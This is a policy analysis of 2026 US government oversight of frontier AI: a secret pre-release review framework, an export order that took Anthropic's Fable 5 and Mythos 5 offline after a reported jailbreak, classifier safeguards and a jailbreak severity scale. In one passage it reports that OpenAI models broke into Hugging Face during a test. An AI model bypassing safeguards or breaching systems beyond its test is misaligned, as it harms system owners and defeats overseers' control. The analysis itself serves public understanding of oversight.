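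Later that month, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and would use it. This is much broader than the framework, which covers only models above the cyber threshold and excludes open weights. He may also have been referring to NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June that told defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their own staff. "Access" could therefore mean buying a commercial service, running a copy inside a classified network or testing an unreleased model. Kosiba didn't say which companies the agency was talking to or whether any had supplied a model before release, and his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully running.

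The NSA helps test models and its director sets the threshold, but the agency also wants to use the models itself. According to *New York Times* reporting cited by Defense One, it has experimentally used versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The agency's hackers are probably among the best people in government to judge how dangerous a model's cyber capabilities are. A developer may still want a written rule that separates testing from operations, and outsiders don't know whether the framework contains one.

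In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework, Semafor reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) argued that secrecy favours the big companies that have read the rules, and noted that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A start-up about to train its first frontier model has no easy way to find out what the government will ask of it.

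On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act to ask ONCD, the White House science office, BIS and the Treasury for the framework's text, the names of participants, the terms they had accepted, the legal authority for the programme and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. It did not ask for the classified tests or threshold. The agencies produced nothing, and it sued on 1 September, asking for a quick ruling because new models were coming out every few weeks or months. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) also objects that the government set up the process without any legal authority. This objection is weaker than the one about secrecy, because agencies need little authority to accept a model that a company offers voluntarily.

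The two sides reached an agreement in September. But in late October ONCD told the group in a letter that it would not produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. An agency that agrees to process a request can usually still claim the Act's exemptions, which protect trade secrets and internal deliberations, among other things. The requester can then ask the judge to reject the claim. Those two exemptions would fit some of the records, such as the details of an unreleased model, but they fit the final rules badly because the government wrote the rules itself and has already shown them to several companies.

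On 4 October President Trump announced another AI body, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chair of the FTC (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force was to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its first known demand, the October mandate to report incidents, covered things that had already gone wrong and did not mention access before release. Section 3 gives neither leader a role, though Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and could influence the framework that way. No change to the framework had become public by early December.

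### Objections and replies

Developers can't plan around the threshold without knowing what it is. If Calder assumes that its model is covered, it may give up a month for nothing. If it assumes the model isn't covered, it may surprise officials with a dangerous model and start a dispute. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* quotes a critic who called the classification of the details "egregious" and pointed out that most staff at AI labs have no security clearance. The people who train a model may therefore not be allowed to know which result would bring it under review.

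Defenders can reply that a developer only has to ask, and that publishing the tests would let companies train their models to score just below the threshold. It would also show foreign governments which abilities worry the United States most. These are good reasons to keep the tasks and exact scores secret, but they don't explain why the procedure is secret too, including how long an answer takes or how a company can appeal a partner's rejection. The government could also describe the threshold roughly without revealing any test, for instance by naming a released model that meets it.

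A second objection is that the framework does not cover models that pose dangers other than hacking, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, unless they also pass the cyber threshold. The AI Now Institute found that the leaked details did not seem to address many of the core concerns about AI safety. The Congressional Research Service described the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to security against threats like cyberattacks.

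There is a practical case for starting with cyber. Models' cyber capabilities had just improved sharply, and defenders can use a month of early access to patch software, whereas a month is too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. CAISI tests for biological risks under its own agreements. The most capable general models also tend to be good at several dangerous things, so a cyber threshold will cover many of the models that worry biologists.

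The reply is weaker for loss of control. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Protect Democracy pointed out that outside evaluators can't tell whether the framework tests for that kind of failure. Better tests would not have been enough, because the framework's access period comes before a release to partners, which may be long after a developer has started running the model internally.

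The framework also depends on developers choosing to take part. The Congressional Research Service warned that it could miss models if major developers declined, if the criteria were too narrow or if the review was too short to find the risks. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) defended it as an "early look" that would make the government more aware of security risks. Even partial participation could achieve that, since a handful of companies make most of the leading American models and the largest of them came to the August briefing. But a voluntary system works worst with a developer that has something to hide, and excluding open-weight models would leave a gap even if every American company cooperated. Other critiques, including the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026),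 question whether developers are free to decline at all.

Officials could also show favouritism in choosing trusted partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical case in which the government gives the Republican National Committee an advanced model before an election but denies it to the Democrats. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, and the order's focus on critical infrastructure would make it hard to justify. The White House said in June that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", but outsiders cannot verify that without a published list of partners or criteria. Even an honest selection will attract suspicion, because early access to a better model is valuable to almost any company.

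Finally, the framework may gather sensitive information in one place. The Congressional Research Service warned that model details and cyber threat data held in federal systems could attract attackers, and that participating companies might face closer questioning about their models' design, training data and test results. The danger depends mostly on how officials access the models. If they use an API, someone who breaks into a government network can't copy the weights. If an agency runs the model on its own classified network, the developer has to rely on that agency to protect the weights, its most valuable asset. The order requires protection against hackers and insiders but does not specify which arrangement to use.

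The clearinghouse creates a similar risk, because a list of serious unpatched flaws would be extremely useful to an attacker. Leaving the same flaws in hundreds of separate inboxes is not obviously safer, and it slows repairs. The risk falls as patches go out, so the clearinghouse should hold details for as short a time as possible. The NSA, one of the agencies involved, may not always want that, because it also breaks into foreign networks and an unpatched flaw can help it do so. Section 2(d) directs the clearinghouse to coordinate repairs but does not forbid the NSA from exploiting a flaw before the patch arrives.

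## The export licence order that took two models offline

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening. Commerce withdrew the requirement 18 days later, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. The order relied on export control law, which may not cover customers who only use a model over the internet.

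### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that use its models to find and repair flaws in important software. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

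Some officials were already uneasy about who was using the earlier Mythos Preview. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials reportedly suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to *Washington Post* reporting they cite.

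The immediate trigger came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models.

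On Friday the administration asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models within 90 minutes. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other public models could produce the same results, but officials disagreed. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm, and by 10 pm both models were offline.

Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic would need an "individually-validated license" before giving a foreign national access, which was impractical for a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

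Anthropic could have blocked internet addresses outside the United States, but the order also covered foreign nationals inside the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so the company suspended access for everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

### The return in two stages

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence Commerce had relied on, whether it had tested other models against the same standard and what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

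On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that he cited "significant progress" in the talks. The exemption let Anthropic restore the model to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 stayed offline for everyone. Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards, because officials knew who would be using it.

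Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. He referred to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, diversion means an item ends up with someone who should not have it.

### What export controls cover

The export regulations cover goods, software and technology that a company sends out of the United States. They also cover reexports, from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Most items don't need a licence for most destinations. A company needs one if Commerce's control list restricts the item for that destination, or if the recipient or the intended use is a concern.

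If an engineer in Boston shows controlled technology to a Canadian colleague who is not a US permanent resident, the deemed export rule treats their company as having exported it to Canada. The rule covers technology and source code, the version of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs.

The June order was an is-informed letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters usually concern particular customers and often precede a public rule. The Anthropic letter was unusual because it covered every foreign national.

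Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The item doesn't have to be on the control list, which helped Commerce because the list had no entry for a running AI model. Officials feared that the models would reach such services, according to a Reuters report carried in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

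Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this fear some factual basis, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The government could reply that a Chinese agency might sign up through a front company in Canada, so a requirement limited to a few countries would be easy to avoid. That is a good reason to cover some customers in friendly countries, but a much weaker reason to cover every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign researchers.

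The other ground was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. These controls are not limited to a few countries, and they can include informing a company that it needs a licence. But section 4817 also sets out a process for identifying such technologies, which involves several agencies and public notice. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed it.

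BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global reported. He was describing BIS's usual practice for is-informed letters. His answer is reasonable for section 744.22(b), but it doesn't explain how Commerce met the requirements of section 4817, which has worldwide reach but a slower procedure than the country-specific section 744.22(b).

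Commerce had a more open alternative. Mayer Brown points out that BIS could publish a control on models with specified technical features, using a holding category for technologies not yet on the control list. Every developer would then know which features cause concern. But publishing a control would take longer than sending a letter, and officials believed they were dealing with an emergency.

### Weights, outputs and the running model

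Both grounds apply only to exports, reexports and transfers, so Commerce had to identify something Anthropic was sending or releasing to foreigners. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities: the model's weights, the dangerous content it can produce, and any access to the running model.

Export law applies most clearly to the weights, because they closely resemble the technical information it already covers. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put some model weights on the control list in January 2025. Commerce said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. Even without that rule, Commerce could plausibly use an is-informed letter to stop Anthropic from sending Fable 5's weights abroad or showing them to foreign staff.

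However, customers never receive the weights, so a control on the weights would have left Fable 5 online. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak.

Dangerous outputs are a more promising legal basis for an order that covers customers. Export regulations define technology as information "required" to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. If Fable 5 gave a user in another country the information required to build one, that answer could be controlled technology, and Anthropic would certainly have released it to the user.

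This theory covers only a small share of the model's output. If the same user asked Fable 5 to summarise a lease, Anthropic would not be exporting anything controlled. Commerce would have to justify a ban on all use as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The theory would also apply to any other model that gives the same answers.

Lutnick's letter named the two models but did not identify any controlled item that their outputs would help someone build. Another problem, according to Harvard Law Review, is that the outputs did not exist yet when Commerce imposed the requirement. BIS has said that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release.

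Commerce therefore needed to show that any use of the running model is an export, which is the hardest of the three to defend. An API user sees only the model's answers. For foreign nationals inside the United States, Commerce has to show a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that even seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release.

The government's best counterargument relies on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers do this to its models. If a rival with enough access can reproduce much of what a model can do, giving access starts to look like transferring the technology.

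The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering object code. The deemed export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can, with difficulty, turn it back into something like the source code, so it would be odd to treat the possibility of distillation more strictly. Distillation also takes a great many queries, so it could justify limits on suspicious accounts much more easily than a ban on every foreign user.

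Anthropic might have had another defence, because the regulations exempt published software. If letting people use Fable 5 counts as releasing the model, Anthropic arguably released it to the whole world on 9 June, which looks like publication. The government could answer that Anthropic had kept the weights secret, but this would support Anthropic's argument that its users had not received the model. The defence would not have worked for Mythos 5, which was available only to selected partners.

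Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers went to court on 23 June.

### Earlier BIS opinions and the Remote Access Security Act

BIS had itself held for years that remote use is not an export. In 2009 it advised that the export regulations did not cover renting out computing power over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, a company could also let foreigners use software hosted on an American server, as long as they could not download the software and did not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology. Fable 5's ordinary users seem to meet these conditions, unless the model's answers are themselves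 controlled technology.

These opinions interpret the regulations and don't bind BIS forever. But they matter because cloud companies built their businesses on them, and BIS still had them on its website when Anthropic's models came back online.

BIS narrowed its position in November 2026, but only for chips. Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced American chips had been renting them in data centres in other countries. Under the new rule, in force since 19 November, a supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes this as an end-use control, which regulates chips according to what the buyer will do with them.

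When BIS wrote a general rule about remote access, it required a licence for shipping a physical object rather than declaring that renting a computer is an export. This suggests the agency is still not confident that the law covers remote use by itself, but the rule doesn't deal with access to AI models, so it doesn't settle the question.

Congress has considered giving BIS that power. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, five months before the Anthropic order, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill would let BIS control a foreign person's access, through the internet or a cloud service, to an item located elsewhere. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that BIS could use the power only where the use of the item could pose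 a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

The House definition is broad enough to cover a foreign user's access to a model like Fable 5, if the model is an item under US export jurisdiction. The Senate version, S. 3519, is narrower. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy think tank, criticises the Senate bill's definition of cloud infrastructure services as too narrow even for controlling rented chips. A law based on the Senate text might not cover AI models at all.

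The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. The advocacy group FDD Action was still urging its passage on 25 June in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and the bill does not appear to have become law since. If the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to start again with a new bill.

Opponents of the June order can argue that the House would not have needed to pass the bill if BIS already had the power. The argument is fair but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power an agency already claims.

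### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The fullest public version of the government's case came from David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, who still co-chaired a presidential advisory council. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote on 13 June that a trusted partner of both sides had bypassed the safeguards that separated Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Sacks said the administration had then acted "reluctantly", and he denied that the order was linked to its earlier clashes with Anthropic, such as the Pentagon dispute.

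Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its statement of 12 June. It said the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, and that this turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic also said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

The two sides largely agree that officials asked for a fix or a withdrawal and that Anthropic kept the model online, but they disagree about how serious the flaw was. "Refused" is a harsh word for what Anthropic did in 90 minutes, especially since its eventual fix required training a new filter.

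Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic's 12 June statement had not mentioned exploit code.

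If the comparison is right, the order kept very little from foreign users, because they could get the same results from models that stayed online. The comparison doesn't prove that the jailbreak was harmless, because the tests covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. They didn't establish whether the same technique would have worked on harder targets that only a Mythos-class model can attack, which is the more important question. Anthropic said the technique did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos, but it had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

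Anthropic's own rules also make the exploit code harder to dismiss. Its July description of Fable 5's safeguards lists exploit development among the high-risk activities the company intends to block, and classes finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk. Security staff often write a small demonstration to confirm that a flaw is real, so the code may have been as routine as the company said, but it was still the kind of output the filters were supposed to catch.

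The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, made a stronger argument for the government in *AISN #75*. Anthropic itself had decided that the model was too dangerous for the public without safeguards, so if users could easily get past them, the public would in effect have the unsafeguarded model. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

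The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. It can't explain the restriction on Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Lutnick's legal ground, diversion to foreign military intelligence, fits the earlier worry about who was on Anthropic's partner list better than it fits a flaw in Fable 5's filters. A source told Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when discussing the jailbreak with the company.

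Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Commerce has not published an evaluation that supports the order.

### The new filter and CAISI's verdict

Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique had bypassed the safeguards only for requests within this margin.

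During the shutdown, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 model answers instead. The classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, so customers could not judge from its announcement how much useful work they would lose.

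A block rate of 99% is less secure than it sounds if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The real risk is probably lower. The block rate is above 99%, Anthropic said the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring may catch someone who makes 100 attempts. But the block rate applies only to the technique that Amazon reported, and a new jailbreak could succeed more often.

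CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. Their assessment of the old safeguards is surprising, because the government had forced the model offline over a flaw in them. Both judgements could be right, since a generally strong set of filters can still have one serious gap. But CAISI's assessment makes it harder to argue that Fable 5 was unusually easy to misuse.

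### What Anthropic promised

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic. The company would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. The detailed terms are not public.

Anthropic announced its own list the same day:

- It will give government partners early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release.
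- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share new safeguards for testing and take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse.
- It will set up teams for joint research on AI security and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary security standard.

Anthropic's early-access promise is broader in one way than Executive Order 14409, which covers only models with strong cyber capabilities. Anthropic did not promise a specific number of days of early access.

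None of these commitments binds Anthropic as a statute or the terms of a licence would. The three in Lutnick's letter come closest, because he reserved the right to reconsider the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Anthropic therefore risks losing its foreign customers again if officials decide that it has broken a promise. Commerce could also act if circumstances change, even if Anthropic keeps all its commitments.

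Commerce would still need legal grounds for a new order. A late report about a jailbreak, for example, would not by itself show that a foreign intelligence service was likely to get the model. But Anthropic could challenge the order only after it took effect. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for bringing the requirement back and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Kessler warned in his July testimony, as S&P Global reported, that BIS could restrict a model's distribution if its developer did not take the route set out in the executive order.

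The four commitments in Anthropic's announcement are voluntary, except where they overlap with Lutnick's conditions. No other developer made them, and the government did not promise to treat a similar flaw in another company's model the same way.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling someone to operate a cyberweapon, while Anthropic called it narrow and minor. They had no agreed measure of its severity. Lutnick's letter of 12 June gave no specific details of the security concern, so Anthropic could not easily tell what fix would be enough. Requiring safeguards that nobody could bypass would have kept the model offline indefinitely, since every current model is vulnerable to some jailbreaks.

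Software companies already have a common way to rate ordinary security flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. In July, Anthropic published a draft equivalent for jailbreaks that it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the level:

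- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The scorer adds the four scores to get a provisional level. People can raise this level if the formula seems to understate the danger, for instance when a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software. They can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

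Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that led a model to find it then, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's finding would also rate at or near CJS-0, since much weaker models produced the same results. If Sacks was right that the technique gave users access to the full abilities of Mythos, it would score high on capability gain and probably on breadth. Officials could have used the scale to decide what to test, starting with whether the technique worked on targets that other models could not handle, but not to determine which account was true.

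Measuring a model's danger against existing tools makes sense when deciding whether to withdraw that model, because withdrawal achieves little if attackers can switch to another. It works less well for judging the whole industry, because the baseline rises as developers release stronger models. A jailbreak once rated critical can later be rated informational even though attackers can do more damage than before, and each company could truthfully say that its own model adds little to the danger.

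In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks by the capability they add, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to the rating system for software flaws. A common rating would help companies decide what to fix first, but export law doesn't refer to one, so Commerce could still act on a jailbreak that the industry rates as minor.

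## Requests and pressure without a legal order

Less than two weeks after the export control order took Anthropic's models offline, OpenAI told its staff that the White House had asked it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed but objected in public, and it released the model to everyone on 9 July. No law had required it to wait. Whether it had a real choice depends mostly on the consequences it would have faced for refusing, and much of the evidence about those consequences comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon earlier in the year.

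### The staged launch of GPT-5.6

The request came from ONCD and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the plan to staff on 24 June. He said the government had asked for a staggered release and that agreeing was the best way to reach a wide release as soon as possible, The Information reported. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview.

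The preview began on 26 June, and about 20 partners were to get access, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz. OpenAI's public account was milder than Altman's memo. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company described the process as sharing names and getting feedback. Sharing names would work like seeking approval if OpenAI dropped any partner that officials disliked. The public accounts don't show whether officials rejected anyone.

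In the same announcement, OpenAI said it didn't believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default", arguing that it kept the best tools from users, developers, companies and cyber defenders. OpenAI's own rules would have allowed a wider release. Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, had found bugs and some building blocks of an attack in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not produced a complete working exploit by itself, so OpenAI rated it below the "critical" level for cyber risk. The company also gave its own reason for caution, saying that test thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model.

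CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". But *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself had said it received a green light from government leaders. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, including Lutnick and Bessent, but didn't say what they were.

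Both accounts can be literally true. The officials gave no legal permission because they had no power to give it, but if a company waits to launch until officials are satisfied, its launch still depends on them.

### The argument that a request amounts to approval

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called it "effectively a backdoor licensing regime", Roytburg and Nolan reported. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

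1. No law requires a developer to comply when officials ask it to delay or limit a release.
2. Refusing carries a serious expected cost, because the officials who ask, or their colleagues, have other powers over the company.
3. Developers know this.
4. They therefore comply much as they would under a licence requirement.

If all of this is right, officials have a power over releases that Congress never gave them, and that power lacks the published criteria a licensing law would normally set.

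Both sides accept that no law requires compliance. The White House official cited the June executive order, whose section 3(c) disclaims any licensing power. The order also fits the GPT-5.6 launch poorly. It lets developers choose trusted partners together with the government, but the framework for doing so didn't exist yet, and nothing in the order suggests officials should approve customers one at a time. Quartz (2026) said the rollout went beyond the voluntary framework.

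Developers also know about the risk, since the order against Anthropic was major news in their industry. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the think tank Abundance Institute, warned that such interventions would make companies "slow-walk new models". He compared the threat to a sword of Damocles over every lab, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos*.

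The claim that developers comply as if they needed a licence is more doubtful, because a company may have its own reasons to cooperate. According to Axios' source, OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. Anthropic had staged the release of Mythos Preview in April because of its own worries about attackers. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* quotes Altman as saying that government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick" and calling the government's technical capabilities "impressive". Through outside testing, a developer may learn about flaws before attackers do, and it is in a better position if something goes wrong later.

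These motives explain the testing much better than they explain the customer list. OpenAI praised the tests but objected to the restrictions on access. It said it accepted the restrictions as "the strongest path to broader availability", which mostly makes sense if it expected that refusing would delay the full launch even longer. If a university laboratory with no power over the company had made the same request, OpenAI might well have let it test the model, and might have chosen a short preview anyway. But it is hard to believe OpenAI would have let the laboratory approve its customers.

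The argument is therefore fairly strong for the access restrictions on GPT-5.6 but weaker for voluntary review as a whole, because OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government testing in 2024, long before either had reason to fear losing a model. One case of compliance also can't show what happens to a developer that refuses. The closest evidence on that is the June order, which came hours after Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable 5, and the longer fight over military use of Claude.

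### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had a special version called Claude Gov. Its terms of use were looser than the commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these contractual promises, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

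In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if Amodei did not, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

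At 3:47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. Hegseth then announced the supply chain risk designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any commercial business with Anthropic, which would have covered work unrelated to defence. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that the government had never before applied such a designation to an American company.

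The formal letter was dated 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, emailed Anthropic about a new contract and said "I think we are very close here". By then agencies including the State Department and the Treasury had begun to drop Claude.

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, but the company told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The judge noted that the government had not rebutted Anthropic's estimate. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company with concerns. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

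### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Hegseth made two contradictory threats and carried out only the one that implied Claude was too dangerous for the military to use. The other implied that Claude was too important for the military to do without.

Section 101 of the Defense Production Act lets the President make a company accept contracts that he considers necessary for national defence, and fill them before other customers' orders. Agencies mostly use it to speed up delivery of products a company already sells, such as electronic parts. Wilfully refusing is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

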